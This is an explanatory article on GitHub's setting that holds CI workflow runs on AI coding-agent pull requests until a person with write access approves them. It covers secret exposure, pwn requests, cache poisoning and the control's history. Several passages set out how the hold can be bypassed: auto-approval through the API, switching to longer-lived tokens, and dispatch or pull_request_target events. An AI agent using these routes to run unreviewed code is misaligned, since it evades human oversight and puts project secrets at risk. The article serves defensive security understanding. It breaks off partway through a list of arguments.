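# Holding CI workflow runs on agent pull requests until a human approves

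## What a pull request sets running, and what the run can reach

GitHub is a website where software projects store their code and people propose changes to it. Many projects there use continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each proposed change. When an AI coding agent proposes the change, GitHub can keep the builds and tests from starting until a person with write access to the project approves them. This hold is a security control. Building and testing a change runs its code on a machine that may have access to passwords and publishing keys, and the hold lets someone read the code first. It also delays the test results. In *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), GitHub acknowledges this delay and announces a setting that lets administrators turn the hold off for Copilot, its own coding agent.

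### From push to test result

A repository holds a project's files and their history. A branch is a separate line of work within the repository, and the default branch, usually named main, contains the version the project treats as current. A developer with write access makes changes on a new branch, pushes (uploads) that branch to GitHub and opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the default branch. People without write access cannot push a branch to the repository, so they make a fork, a copy of the repository under their own account, and open the pull request from there.

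*Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) includes a short workflow from Excalidraw, an open-source drawing program. A workflow is a text file in the repository's `.github/workflows` directory that lists what GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service, should run and on which event. An event is some activity in the repository, in this case a pull request aimed at Excalidraw's master branch. This workflow measures the size of the program's packaged code. It defines one job, named `size`, with two steps. The first checks out the code, which means copying it from the repository onto a machine, and the second builds the code and measures the result. Each step uses an action, a ready-made piece of automation that anyone can publish for others to use. GitHub maintains the action that checks out the code, and an outside developer maintains the one that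 measures it.

When a contributor opens a pull request, GitHub creates a workflow run, which is one execution of the workflow, and sends its jobs to a runner, the machine that executes them. GitHub supplies a fresh virtual machine for each run, though projects can also connect their own machines. The runner downloads the code, fetches the actions and other software the project depends on, and carries out the steps in order. It then reports the outcome to GitHub, which shows it on the pull request's page as a passed or failed check. Many projects require certain checks, and according to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, a pull request cannot merge while a required check is pending.

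Unless the workflow file specifies otherwise, a `pull_request` workflow runs when a contributor opens a pull request and again each time they add commits (saved sets of changes), according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*. GitHub makes a trial merge of the contributor's branch with the one it would join, and the tests run on the resulting merge commit rather than on the contributor's branch alone. If the two branches conflict, `pull_request` workflows do not run until someone resolves the conflict.

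### Why testing a change means executing it

Checking out code is harmless in itself because it only copies files, but the next command can be dangerous. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* gives the example of a workflow that checks out a contributor's code and then runs `make test`. The `make` program looks up what to do for "test" in a file called a Makefile, which is part of the copied code. A contributor can therefore put any command in the Makefile, and the runner will execute it even though the workflow file hasn't changed.

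Excalidraw's size check has the same property. It runs a build script named `build:esm`, whose commands are in project files that a pull request can change. Test files are programs too, so a test that checks a function's output can also read the machine's stored settings and send them somewhere. Commands that install dependencies, such as `npm install` for JavaScript projects, can execute code that comes with the packages they fetch, so adding one line to a list of dependencies may bring in a large amount of code that appears nowhere in the pull request. Configuration files can also cause code to run, and GitHub warns that "execution does not require an obvious build step."

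Sometimes the contributor does not need to change a file. Fares and colleagues describe workflows that paste the title of a pull request into a shell command. If the title contains a command, the runner may execute it. GitHub-hosted runners also do not scan for malicious code that a job downloads, according to GitHub's *Compromised runners*.

### What that code can reach

Nearly every job has a GITHUB_TOKEN, a credential for acting on the repository. GitHub creates a new token for each job, limits it to the repository that contains the workflow, and lets it expire when the job finishes. The token's scopes, which are separate permissions for areas such as the repository's contents, issues and packages, determine what its holder can do. GitHub's *Automatic token authentication* describes two possible defaults for a project. Under the permissive default, the token can read and write in nearly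 all of these areas, so code in the job could push commits or alter releases. The restricted default allows little more than reading the repository's contents.

Workflow authors can narrow the scopes further, but many have not. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) reports that a scan of the repositories behind packages on PyPI, the main public index of Python software, flagged 102,235 of them for excessive permissions. That figure is an upper bound on how many an attacker could exploit, because the scan covered only workflow files and would miss, for instance, that a project had switched its default to read-only in GitHub's settings.

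Secrets are a more valuable target than GITHUB_TOKEN. A secret is a credential that the project stores with GitHub for its workflows to use, such as a key for publishing a new release or a password for a cloud account. Some secrets belong to one repository, while organization secrets can be shared by several. A stolen publishing key usually works until somebody notices the theft and replaces it, whereas GITHUB_TOKEN stops working when the job ends. A job normally receives only the secrets its workflow file names, but this is weak protection if the person proposing the change can also edit that file.

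Caches give an attacker a less direct route. A cache is a set of files, often downloaded dependencies, that one run saves so that later runs can start faster. Runs restore these files as they are, so if an attacker can plant altered files in a cache, a more privileged workflow may later execute them. This is known as cache poisoning. GitHub's *Dependency caching* advises projects never to keep secrets in a cache, since a pull request from a fork can restore it. GitHub stopped low-trust events from writing to the default branch's cache (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). Ordinary `pull_request` runs can still write, but only to a cache of their own.

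What a run can reach also depends on the machine it runs on. A GitHub-hosted runner is disposable and holds little beyond what the job brings to it. A self-hosted runner is a machine that the project owns, often inside a company's network. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, warns in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* that such machines may hold old credentials and internal data, and that an attacker could use one for lasting remote access. It says they should generally never be attached to public repositories, where anyone with a fork might get code onto them. Both kinds of runner usually have an internet connection for downloading dependencies. An attacker can use the same connection to send out stolen secrets, so OWASP suggests monitoring or restricting outgoing traffic.

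### How the branch and the trigger change the privileges

Few runs can reach all of this. A run's privileges depend mainly on whether the branch is in the repository or in a fork, and on whether the `pull_request` or `pull_request_target` event starts the workflow. Both events respond to the same activity, such as someone opening a pull request, but GitHub handles them very differently. The table shows the privileges for public repositories.

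| Source of the change and trigger | Version of the workflow file that runs | What GITHUB_TOKEN may do | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch inside the repository, `pull_request` | The one in the pull request's merge commit, including any edits by the contributor | Whatever the project's settings and the workflow permit, which can include writing | Available |
| Fork, `pull_request` | The one in the pull request's merge commit, including any edits by the contributor | Read only | None apart from GITHUB_TOKEN |
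| Fork, `pull_request_target` | The one on the repository's default branch | Read and write, unless the project narrows it | Available |

A stranger can rewrite the workflow file in a fork, and GitHub will run the rewritten version under `pull_request`, so it withholds nearly everything an attacker would want from those runs. GitHub (2021) gave protection against malicious users as the reason. That leaves an attacker mostly the runner's computing power, along with anything exposed in caches or on a self-hosted machine. Owners of private repositories have separate settings for whether pull requests from forks run workflows at all and what permissions those runs get.

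GitHub designed `pull_request_target` for tasks that need more access, such as labeling a stranger's pull request. The workflow file comes from the default branch, where the stranger cannot change it. Since the change described in GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), this is true whichever branch the pull request targets. The arrangement is safe as long as the workflow only reads the fork's code and never runs it. It fails when a workflow author, wanting to run tests that need a secret, has the workflow check out and execute the fork's code, because that code then runs with the project's own credentials. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", and GitHub (2026) names it as the root cause of multiple supply-chain incidents, meaning attacks that reach a program's users through the software that goes into it.

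The mistake is possible in many projects. The PyPI scan found 7,025 repositories with dangerous triggers, although many of those workflows may never execute a stranger's code. In November 2026, two security developers at the Python Software Foundation, quoted in Slashdot's *Python Devs Document 'De-fanging Dangerous Triggers In GitHub Actions'* (2026), were still warning projects about them. The current version of GitHub's checkout action refuses the common forms of the pattern. In *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), GitHub set December 2 as the date for blocking the trigger in public repositories unless a policy explicitly allows it.

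Branches inside the repository get the least scrutiny of the three. Only people with write access can push one, and by default they can all trigger workflows (GitHub, 2026). If a contributor edits the workflow file, GitHub runs the edited version with access to the project's secrets. A malicious colleague could add a line that names a publishing key and sends it elsewhere. GitHub's defaults rest on the assumption that a project trusts everyone it gives write access, which is harder to assume of a coding agent.

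### What a coding agent does when it opens a pull request

Copilot cloud agent follows the usual sequence. A person gives it a task, for example by assigning it an issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests). According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent then works for up to 59 minutes in its own temporary environment, where it can explore and edit the code and run tests. It pushes its commits to a branch and can open one pull request for the task. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the environment has a firewall and read-only access to the repository, that the agent responds only to people with write permission, and that it can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`.

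The agent's code may have run several times before anyone sees the pull request, but only within the limits of that environment. However, because Copilot's branch is inside the repository, the project's own `pull_request` workflows could run on it with the same write permissions and secrets as on a colleague's branch. GitHub therefore treats Copilot as an outside contributor, whose workflows don't run until a person approves them.

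Whether runs started by other agents wait for approval depends largely on the account or credential that opens the pull request. If an agent works inside a workflow and opens the pull request with GITHUB_TOKEN, the resulting runs need approval. If the same agent uses a personal access token, which is a key that a user creates to act under their own account, GitHub lets the runs start automatically. If a developer has an agent write code on a laptop and then pushes it personally, GitHub's rules treat it like any other push by that developer. For security purposes, all of these are agent pull requests, because an AI system wrote the code that the runner will execute.

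### Approving a run and approving a merge

GitHub uses "approve" for two decisions about the same pull request. Run approval lets held workflows run. On a Copilot pull request, someone with write access gives it by pressing "Approve and run workflows". Merge approval is a reviewer's consent to add the change to the main code, and a project can require one or more merge approvals before anyone merges.

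GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* gives different advice for approving a run and for merging. Before approving a run, the person should inspect the proposed changes, especially those in the `.github/workflows` directory, and decide whether they are comfortable running the project's workflows on that branch. Before a merge, GitHub asks for a thorough review of the whole pull request. If the project requires approvals to merge, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work does not count toward the required number. Microsoft's page mentions this rule directly after a sentence about approving Actions runs, so a reader could easily think it covers those approvals too, but GitHub's wording ties it to the reviews that a merge requires.

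Run approval usually comes before merge approval, because reviewers want to see the test results before deciding whether to merge. A reviewer can reasonably approve a run for code that may well be wrong, since the tests are there to find that out. The reviewer only has to judge whether the code is safe to execute on that machine with those credentials. A mistake in that judgment can do damage even if the code is never merged. For example, code can copy a publishing key during the run, and closing the pull request a minute later does not undo that.

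## From cryptocurrency mining on forks to coding agents: how the hold arose

Project maintainers had to judge whether strangers' code was safe to run years before coding agents began opening pull requests. GitHub introduced its own hold in 2021 to stop people from mining cryptocurrency on its machines, and only later used it to protect secrets. This history explains some odd features of the present rules, such as the default of deciding whether to hold an outsider's run by whether that person is new to the project, regardless of what the change contains.

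### Approval in older CI systems

Jenkins is an open-source CI server that projects install on their own machines, so a stranger's code can do lasting damage there. Its *GitHub Pull Request Builder* add-on tests pull requests from GitHub. If the author isn't on a list of trusted people, the add-on posts the comment "Can one of the admins verify this patch?" An administrator can reply "test this please" for a single run, "ok to test" to accept the pull request for testing, or "add to whitelist" to trust the author from then on. A project can also trust every member of a GitHub organization. Syncthing, a file-synchronization program, adopted the same commands. Under its contributor guide, *Interacting with Jenkins*, an administrator gives a stranger's patch "a manual look over to prevent shenanigans" before the tests start.

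The Jenkins project has since deprecated the add-on, which has unresolved security vulnerabilities, and recommends a successor, GitHub Branch Source. In the Jenkins bug report *Block PRs from forks from untrusted users*, a user complained that moving to the successor meant losing the hold. Jesse Glick replied that the successor ignores an untrusted contributor's edits to the Jenkinsfile, Jenkins' equivalent of a GitHub workflow file. This only partly replaces the hold, because a contributor can also put commands in a Makefile or a test.

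Kubernetes, a large open-source project for running software across many machines, starts tests automatically for members of its GitHub organization. Other people's pull requests wait until a member comments `/ok-to-test`. The project's software originally had to search all the comments on a pull request for this approval. *KEP-2290* (2018) proposed recording the approval as a label, and developers added the label that October. It applies to the whole pull request, so tests also run on commits the contributor adds later.

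Microsoft added a similar option to Azure Pipelines, its CI service, in 2019. Until then, any pull request on GitHub could start a build, which Microsoft's *Azure Pipelines* release notes describe as risky "since the build would start without your review." With the option on, a pull request isn't built until someone on the project comments `/AzurePipelines run`. In 2023, Microsoft let organizations impose a stricter version on all their projects. In that version, builds of pull requests from forks need a comment to start, get no secrets and have fewer permissions than normal builds. Organizations can also set a milder policy, such as requiring the comment only when the author is neither a team member nor a contributor.

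GitLab, another site for hosting code, was concerned with secrets from the start. It calls a pull request a "merge request" and a CI run a "pipeline". An outside contributor who wants a pipeline to run in the parent project must ask a member to start it. The contributor's code then runs with that member's permissions and the parent project's CI variables, which can include secrets. GitLab's design proposal, *Allow parent project's developers to create pipelines for merge requests*, describes the manual step as a drawback but also as a chance to check for code that steals secrets. According to GitLab's *Merge request pipelines*, the member must accept a security warning before the pipeline runs. No warning appears if the member starts it through GitLab's API or with the `/rebase` command.

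CircleCI, a commercial CI service, withholds secrets instead of delaying the run. A project can choose whether to build pull requests from forks, and a separate setting, which CircleCI (2019) described as off by default, controls whether those builds receive secrets. With that setting off, a stranger's code can run immediately but without the project's secrets. Some teams turn it on deliberately, and CircleCI's *Security advisory* warns them that anyone who opens a pull request from a fork can then read every secret in the project's environment. It recommends that they replace all secrets exposed this way, because they cannot find out afterwards whether somebody copied them.

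None of these controls depends on whether a person or an AI system wrote the change. Under the Jenkins and Kubernetes rules, an agent has to wait if it uses its own unfamiliar account, but not if it works through a trusted member's account. Azure's 2019 option holds everyone's builds, including an agent's. The GitLab and CircleCI controls concern forks, so they don't apply to an agent that pushes to a branch in the project itself.

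### Mining through pull requests

GitHub Actions originally gave public projects free computing time and ran workflows on pull requests from forks immediately, without waiting for approval. From the fall of 2020, attackers used such pull requests to mine cryptocurrency, which earns miners money for performing calculations.

In April 2021, Jennings collected reports of the attacks in *Cryptominers flooding GitHub—and other cloudy dev services*. An attacker would fork a legitimate project, add a workflow that ran mining software, and open a pull request to the original project. GitHub ran the workflow right away, so the maintainer did not have to accept anything. In one version, the workflow downloaded a miner named `npm.exe`, which made it look like the standard JavaScript package tool.

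Thibault Duponchelle, a developer whose project received one of these pull requests, took about seven minutes to stop all the jobs it had started and close the request. Within another five minutes, the pull request and its author's account disappeared because GitHub had flagged the account for suspicious activity. Duponchelle then disabled Actions on the repository. Jennings thought there was little else an owner could do at the time.

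Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said that pull requests from forks were not the main way miners took computing power from GitHub. Some miners used their own projects, where no maintainer could stop the runs. In one such campaign, reported by Assaf Morag, 11 GitHub accounts created 51 projects that imitated popular software. Together with 56 accounts on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software, they produced about 30,000 mining sessions in three days.

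Friedman also wrote that there were good reasons to test outside contributions "without taxing maintainers with the cognitive load" of deciding whether each one deserved a run. But he expected miners to use up all the available computing power if GitHub did nothing, and he complained that fighting them also took up engineers' time.

### GitHub's response in April 2021

Later that month, GitHub began requiring approval for workflow runs on newcomers' pull requests. It said in its announcement that the number of abusers had grown as cryptocurrency prices rose, and that its staff had spent thousands of hours on the problem. The abuse was slowing the service and disrupting open-source projects. Because the mining code ran on the repository that received the pull request, GitHub could also flag or block the maintainer's account for something a stranger had done.

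GitHub redirected its enforcement to the account that hosted the fork. It also stopped workflows from running on a first-time contributor's pull request until someone with write access approved them. The contributor saw a message explaining the wait, and the maintainer saw a button labeled "Approve and run".

Each approval covered only the current commit, so the maintainer had to approve again if the contributor pushed another. Otherwise, an attacker could have gotten a harmless change approved and then added the miner, a weakness the Kubernetes label has. GitHub applied the rule by default with no way to opt out at launch, but planned to add more settings. After talking with several maintainers, it considered the rule "a good balance between manual approval and existing automated workflows."

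The announcement gave abuse of computing resources as the reason for the hold and did not mention stolen secrets. Workflows from public forks already ran without secrets. GitHub's documentation from August 2021 described abusive workflows as "an annoyance for maintainers." Holding only first-time contributors' runs makes sense against this abuse, since a miner who keeps creating new accounts will nearly always be new to the project. It is less useful against someone willing to earn a project's trust first.

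### The settings for outside contributors

In May 2021, GitHub released a test version of an API that let maintainers approve these runs from their own programs instead of pressing the button. In July, it responded to feedback by adding settings that control which contributors need approval. GitHub's current documentation lists three levels for public repositories.

| Setting | Whose runs wait for approval |
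|---|---|
| First-time contributors who are new to GitHub | People who are new to GitHub and have never had a commit or pull request merged into the repository |
| First-time contributors (the default) | Anyone who has never had a commit or pull request merged into the repository |
| All external contributors | Anyone who is not a member or owner of the repository or a member of its organization |

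None of the three turns the hold off completely. GitHub checks both the author of the pull request and the person whose action triggered the run, so a trusted author's pull request can still wait if someone who needs approval triggers it.

Under the first two levels, once a project has merged anything from a contributor, that person's later runs start automatically. GitHub warns that an attacker could qualify by getting a maintainer to accept a typo fix, even as part of somebody else's pull request. The strictest level prevents this, but regular contributors from outside the organization then have to wait for approval every time. An agent with its own account could also qualify under the first two levels after one merged change, even if its next change is much riskier.

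GitHub still explains these settings mainly as a way to limit who can use its computing power. It tells projects with self-hosted runners to take other precautions whichever setting they choose, because malicious code will still reach their machines if a maintainer approves it or the author is exempt. The settings also don't delay `pull_request_target` workflows, which have access to secrets, because GitHub trusts those workflows and always lets them start.

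In November 2022, GitHub (2022) extended approval to forks of private repositories. The change was meant for "inner source", in which a company's developers contribute to one another's projects much as outsiders contribute to open-source ones. The stated purpose was to have someone review the code before it ran. Approval can protect more here because the owner of a private repository can choose to give runs from forks access to secrets and a token with write permission. If the owner also requires approval, runs from collaborators without write permission wait until someone with that permission approves them.

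### From computing time to secrets

Other services adopted similar rules, sometimes for different reasons. The developers of Gitea, self-hosted software for hosting code, copied GitHub's default for first-time contributors. They called automatic runs a security risk because anyone could open a pull request with a workflow altered to execute a malicious script. Their version is looser than GitHub's in that a user needs a maintainer's approval only once. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has a comparable control in its CodeBuild service. According to AWS's *Pull request comment approval*, the control is on by default for new projects, and an approver can name the exact commit to build.

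In April 2025, GitHub announced that events authored by Copilot would no longer start workflows automatically and that approval would work the same way as for forks (GitHub, 2025). GitHub needed a separate rule because the settings for outside contributors do not cover branches inside the repository, such as Copilot's. The hold, designed for fork runs with little to steal, now also covered runs that could expose a publishing key.

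The 2025 announcement described its new controls only as improving security and flexibility. In March 2026, GitHub gave the risk to secrets as the reason for the hold. Copilot's runs wait by default each time because it cannot earn an exemption through merged work, as a person can under the default setting for forks.

GitHub was also tightening access to secrets in ways that did not involve approval. An environment is a deployment target, such as a live website, that can have its own secrets and rules about which branches may use it. For pull requests, GitHub had checked those rules against the contributor's branch. In November 2025, it switched to checking them against the reference that the workflow runs on, to prevent unintended access to an environment's secrets.

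During 2026, GitHub extended the hold, made it optional for Copilot, and added related restrictions:

- **March 13:** GitHub let administrators turn off the hold for Copilot.
- **March 26:** GitHub (2026) set out plans for rules on who can start workflows and which events can trigger them.
- **June 11:** GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026) extended run approval to pull requests from the GitHub Actions bot, whose pull requests previously could not run workflows at all.
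- **June 18:** GitHub released a public preview of the planned rules, which can apply to Copilot as well as to people.
- **June 18:** GitHub scheduled its checkout action's new protection against "pwn requests" for older supported versions, starting July 16.
- **July 28:** GitHub (2026) announced an automatic hold for potentially malicious runs in public repositories.
- **November 2:** GitHub postponed its default block on `pull_request_target` in public repositories by a month, to December 2.

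## How a held run works on GitHub, step by step

Suppose a developer assigns Copilot an issue about slow search results. The project has five workflows: unit tests, a style checker, a build, a documentation build and a size check like Excalidraw's. All five start only on `pull_request`. Copilot writes a fix, opens a pull request, and later pushes two rounds of changes the developer asks for. Under GitHub's default settings, each of the three pushes leaves five workflow runs waiting for approval.

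### From the push to the hold

Before the pull request is complete, Copilot checks its own code for security problems and requests a review from Copilot code review, GitHub's automated reviewer. According to GitHub, Copilot tries to fix any problems these checks find. They are separate from the project's workflows, which have not run yet.

An earlier version of GitHub's documentation describes the agent's credentials as allowing only simple push operations. Copilot can use them to upload its work, but they would not let it approve its own runs.

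When Copilot opens the pull request, GitHub looks for workflows that respond to the event. All five match, so it creates five runs.

Before starting any job, GitHub checks which account caused the event. Copilot is both the pull request's author and the actor, the account whose action triggered the run. The developer who assigned the issue has write access, but that access does not exempt Copilot's runs.

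The author and the actor can differ when a developer pushes commits to Copilot's branch, which GitHub allows. GitHub describes the hold as applying when Copilot pushes, which suggests that a developer's push would start the workflows immediately and execute everything on the branch, including any Copilot code that nobody had approved. Under the rule for forks, however, a run waits if either account needs approval. GitHub's description doesn't make clear which happens on a Copilot branch, so it is safer to read Copilot's earlier commits before pushing a new one.

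GitHub then gives each of the five runs the conclusion `action_required`. It introduced this for Copilot in the April 2025 change, using its existing mechanism for forks. A conclusion is normally the outcome of a finished run, such as success or failure. GitHub also records a held run's status as `completed`, so a program that checks only the status could mistake it for a finished run. *Workflow Requested*, a workflow file from an Apache Software Foundation project, checks both fields. It starts a job that checks a pull request's labels only if another run has the status `completed` and the conclusion `action_required`.

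No job has started, so no runner has downloaded Copilot's code, and the code cannot reach a GITHUB_TOKEN or any secret. There are also no test results, so if the project requires the unit tests to pass, nobody can merge the pull request until someone approves the run and the tests succeed. If the project has no required checks, a person can merge the change while all five runs are still waiting. Any workflows triggered by pushes to main would then run the code without waiting for approval, because a person did the merging.

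### Who can approve a run, and how

Anyone with write access to the repository can approve a held run. GitHub's April 2025 announcement first mentions administrators, but its details and the current documentation both refer to write access. The developer who gave Copilot the task can therefore approve its runs, even though their approval of the pull request would not count toward the number required to merge it.

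GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks* gives the steps for a pull request from a fork. The approver opens the pull request, inspects the changes in the "Files changed" tab, and then clicks "Awaiting approval", which opens a panel with an "Approve workflows to run" button. On a Copilot pull request, the approver clicks "Approve and run workflows" in the merge box, the part of the page that shows whether the pull request can merge.

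A program can also approve runs through GitHub's API by sending a request with the run's ID, one request per run. The program needs a token, and a fine-grained token (one limited to particular permissions) must have write permission for Actions. GitHub's API reference describes this request only for first-time contributors' pull requests from public forks, in much the same words as the May 2021 announcement. But according to the 2025 announcement, a token with write permission for Actions can approve any run marked `action_required`, which would include Copilot's.

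GitHub therefore does not guarantee that a human approves each run. When it receives an approval request through the API, it checks that the token has enough permission. A project's maintainers could write a script that approves every held run as soon as it appears, and someone who stole a suitable token could do the same.

GitHub has a stricter approval rule for the potentially malicious runs it began holding automatically in July 2026. An approver has to release those runs while logged in to GitHub's website. GitHub was responding to attacks that used stolen GitHub credentials to push malicious workflows. If the API could release those runs, an attacker might be able to approve them with the same stolen credential.

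An approved run has the same privileges it would have had without the hold. A careless approval can therefore do more damage on a Copilot pull request, whose branch is inside the repository, than on a stranger's pull request from a public fork.

GitHub says it treats workflows triggered by pull requests from Dependabot, its bot for updating dependencies, as if they came from a fork, so their token is limited and they can't access ordinary secrets. For Copilot's pull requests, GitHub uses the approval step for forks but doesn't reduce the workflows' privileges.

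### Five workflows and three pushes

After Copilot's first push, the developer finds five held runs in the merge box, reads the change and presses the button. GitHub's wording implies that one click starts all five. According to the 2025 announcement, every held run associated with the pull request appears in the merge box. The Copilot instructions describe a single button that allows "workflows", in the plural, to run, and the documentation for the GitHub Actions bot also describes one button for starting "the runs".

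The tests pass, but the developer wants a clearer variable name and asks for it in a comment that mentions `@copilot`. When Copilot pushes a second version, GitHub treats the push as a new event and creates five more runs. These also wait, because the first approval does not carry over. The same thing happens after the third push.

If five workflows run on each of three pushes, GitHub holds 15 runs. If one click releases all the runs from a push, the developer needs three clicks. A program using the API would need 15 requests, because each request covers a single run. Adding workflows would increase the held runs and API requests but not the clicks. Each extra push would require another click, and a careful developer would also look at the code again.

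The developer could instead approve only after the third push. That is quicker for the developer, but Copilot would have to make both revisions without results from the project's own workflows. It also leaves ten older runs waiting, and GitHub doesn't make clear whether that approval would start them too.

This matters because each run belongs to a particular version of the code. Suppose Copilot's first version included a test that sent the machine's stored settings to an outside server, and the second version removed it. The "Files changed" tab would no longer show the test, because it compares the current branch with main. If one of the first five runs started now, it would still execute that test. An approver using the API can avoid this by choosing only the IDs of the newest runs.

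A similar problem could arise if Copilot pushes again while the developer is reading. The steps GitHub describes for its website don't include naming the commit being approved, although AWS's comparable control allows the approver to name one. The developer can reduce the risk by waiting until Copilot has finished the task and requested a review, then checking that no new commits have arrived before pressing the button.

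GitHub deletes a run that has waited for more than 30 days. In the example, if the developer approved only the third set of runs and forgot about the other ten, GitHub would eventually delete those ten without executing them. If it deleted all 15, the pull request would remain, and another push would create five new runs.

### Which agents' runs wait

GitHub decides whether to hold a run based on the account that triggered the event, not on whether an AI system wrote the code. Copilot acts under its own account, so GitHub can recognize it and hold its runs even when the branch is inside the repository.

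GitHub's documentation of the hold has no special rule for other companies' coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor, Cognition's Devin and Google's Jules, so what happens depends on how each one connects to GitHub. An agent may act through a user's account, for example with a personal access token, or through a GitHub App, an integration that has its own identity and receives permissions when somebody installs it on a repository. An app uses a temporary credential called an installation access token.

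salmanmkc and Clark, in *Document GITHUB_TOKEN pull request workflow approval behavior*, an update to GitHub's documentation, explain that an app's installation token works like a personal access token inside a workflow: `pull_request` runs start without the approval that GITHUB_TOKEN would require.

The table applies these rules to the different arrangements. Except in the last row, the branch is inside the repository.

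| How the agent opens or updates the pull request | Account GitHub sees | What happens to `pull_request` runs |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Copilot | They wait after every push, unless an administrator has turned the hold off |
| Any agent inside a workflow, using GITHUB_TOKEN | `github-actions[bot]` | They wait after every push |
| Any agent inside a workflow, using a personal access token | The user who created the token | They start automatically |
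| Any agent inside a workflow, using an app's installation token | The app | They start automatically |
| Codex, Claude Code, Cursor, Devin or Jules, using the account of someone with write access | The user | They should start automatically |
| Codex, Claude Code, Cursor, Devin or Jules, using the company's own GitHub App | The app | They should start automatically |
| Any agent working from a fork of a public repository | The author of the pull request and the actor | They wait if the outside-contributor setting requires approval for either account |

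The two rows for other companies' agents are inferences from GitHub's general rules. The inference is more certain for an agent that uses a user's account, because GitHub by default lets anyone with write access trigger workflows. For an agent that uses a company's app, the inference relies on a rule GitHub wrote for apps used inside workflows. The rule probably also applies to an app running on the company's own servers, because it has the same kind of token. GitHub could still treat one of these apps differently, as it did Copilot, and an administrator can now restrict which apps may trigger workflows.

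One product can also belong in several rows. Claude Code, for instance, can run on a developer's laptop or inside a workflow. To find out whether an agent's runs will wait for approval, a project can check the account name on a recent pull request and the credential the agent used.

In a project with more than one agent, these rules might hold Copilot's runs while another agent's start immediately, even though both agents' branches are inside the repository and both sets of runs can reach the same publishing key. The second agent's runs start because the project has given its account write access, not because its code is safer to execute.

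Switching credentials inside a workflow to avoid the hold and get test results sooner also adds a security risk. GITHUB_TOKEN exists only while a job runs, but a personal access token or an app's private key lasts longer, and the project has to store it as a secret and protect it.

### Pull requests from the GitHub Actions bot

`github-actions[bot]` is the account that appears when a workflow acts with `GITHUB_TOKEN`. For example, a project might have a workflow that runs a coding agent every night to fix a failing test, then opens a pull request with the result. Until June 2026, that pull request would not have triggered the project's CI.

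To prevent loops, GitHub ignored nearly all events that came from GITHUB_TOKEN. Otherwise, a workflow that ran on every push and also pushed its own commit could keep triggering itself. As a side effect, the bot's pull requests had no test results, and GitHub acknowledged that people could accidentally merge them without CI. A reviewer who saw no failed checks might easily have assumed that the tests had passed.

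Since the June change, GitHub creates runs when a workflow uses GITHUB_TOKEN to open, update or reopen a pull request, but the runs wait for approval. The merge box shows a banner, and anyone with write access can start the runs. A loop still can't continue unless a person approves each round. GitHub also cited security, saying that generated code should not automatically run workflows that may have access to sensitive information.

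In April 2025, GitHub stopped Copilot's workflows from starting automatically, so projects had to wait longer for test results. The June 2026 change had the opposite effect, because it let the bot's pull requests get results, which they couldn't before. GitHub described the resulting behavior as matching Copilot's.

salmanmkc and Clark explain that other activity on a pull request, such as adding a label or editing the title, still creates no runs when it comes from GITHUB_TOKEN. A plain push with that token doesn't either. However, `workflow_dispatch`, which starts a workflow on request, and `repository_dispatch`, which lets a program start one through the API, both create runs that do not wait for approval. If an agent's GITHUB_TOKEN has permission to send these events, the agent can start a workflow that accepts them without anyone's approval.

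By default, GitHub prevents workflows in a new organization from creating or approving pull requests, so many organizations will not see pull requests from the bot unless they change this setting. An owner can allow both by enabling "Allow GitHub Actions to create and approve pull requests". "Approve" here means approving a pull request for merging, not releasing held runs.

The June change applies to github.com, including GitHub Enterprise Cloud. When salmanmkc and Clark documented it, GitHub had not yet added it to Enterprise Server, the version companies install on their own machines.

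### Events that start without approval

Some workflows connected with a pull request can run without approval, even in a project that requires approval for every outside contributor. When a pull request comes from a fork, GitHub sends five kinds of event to the original repository. According to GitHub, the approval setting covers three of them: `pull_request`, `pull_request_review` and `pull_request_review_comment`. For these three, GitHub uses the workflow file from the pull request's merge commit, and an outside contributor may have rewritten that file.

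The other two are `pull_request_target` and `issue_comment`, which GitHub sends when someone comments on the pull request. For both, GitHub takes the workflow file from the default branch and lets the run start. It does the same for `workflow_run`, which responds to another workflow's activity. Apache's label check uses `workflow_run`, and the check can start while the run that triggered it is still waiting for approval.

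These events can be unsafe even when the workflow file is trusted. Suppose an `issue_comment` workflow downloads a pull request's code and measures its speed whenever somebody comments "/benchmark". Unless the workflow checks who is commenting, a stranger can open a pull request from a fork and start the benchmark by posting that comment. The ordinary tests will wait for approval, but the benchmark will run the stranger's code at once, possibly with access to the project's secrets. GitHub describes this general pattern as a form of "pwn request".

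GitHub did not extend run approval to these events in 2026, and its documentation still exempts `pull_request_target` from the approval settings. Instead, GitHub added the default block on that trigger in public repositories, scheduled for December 2. Before then, the rule ran in "evaluate mode", so workflows continued while GitHub recorded which ones it would have blocked. GitHub also planned two-hour trials on November 9 and 16, during which blocked workflows would appear as failed runs with an error message.

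Unlike a held run, a blocked run has no button that lets it proceed. Maintainers who still need the trigger have to write a policy that allows it, which they can limit to particular workflow files. Runs that the policy allows start without approval, as they did before. The default block does not apply to private repositories or to the `issue_comment` and `workflow_run` triggers.

It is less clear whether a run waits for approval when Copilot triggers `pull_request_target`. The 2025 announcement applied the hold to "Copilot authored events" without listing exceptions, but it described the mechanism as the same one GitHub uses for forks, where runs from this trigger never wait. The GitHub Actions bot cannot trigger `pull_request_target` workflows with GITHUB_TOKEN.

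A project that uses this trigger alongside Copilot should therefore not rely on the hold or on the checkout action's protection, which covers only code from forks. A workflow could still download the agent's code from Copilot's branch and run it with the project's credentials.

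## The case for holding every agent run until a person approves

When Copilot opens a pull request or pushes changes, GitHub treats it "like an outside contributor in an open source project." As with an outsider's code, usually nobody at the project has read Copilot's code when it arrives. GitHub wants a person to decide whether the workflows should run because they may have access to secrets or permission to change the repository.

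The argument for applying this to every agent has four steps:

1. Running a project's workflows on a change executes the change, with whatever credentials those workflows have.
2. A coding agent may have read text written by strangers, and that text may have influenced its code.
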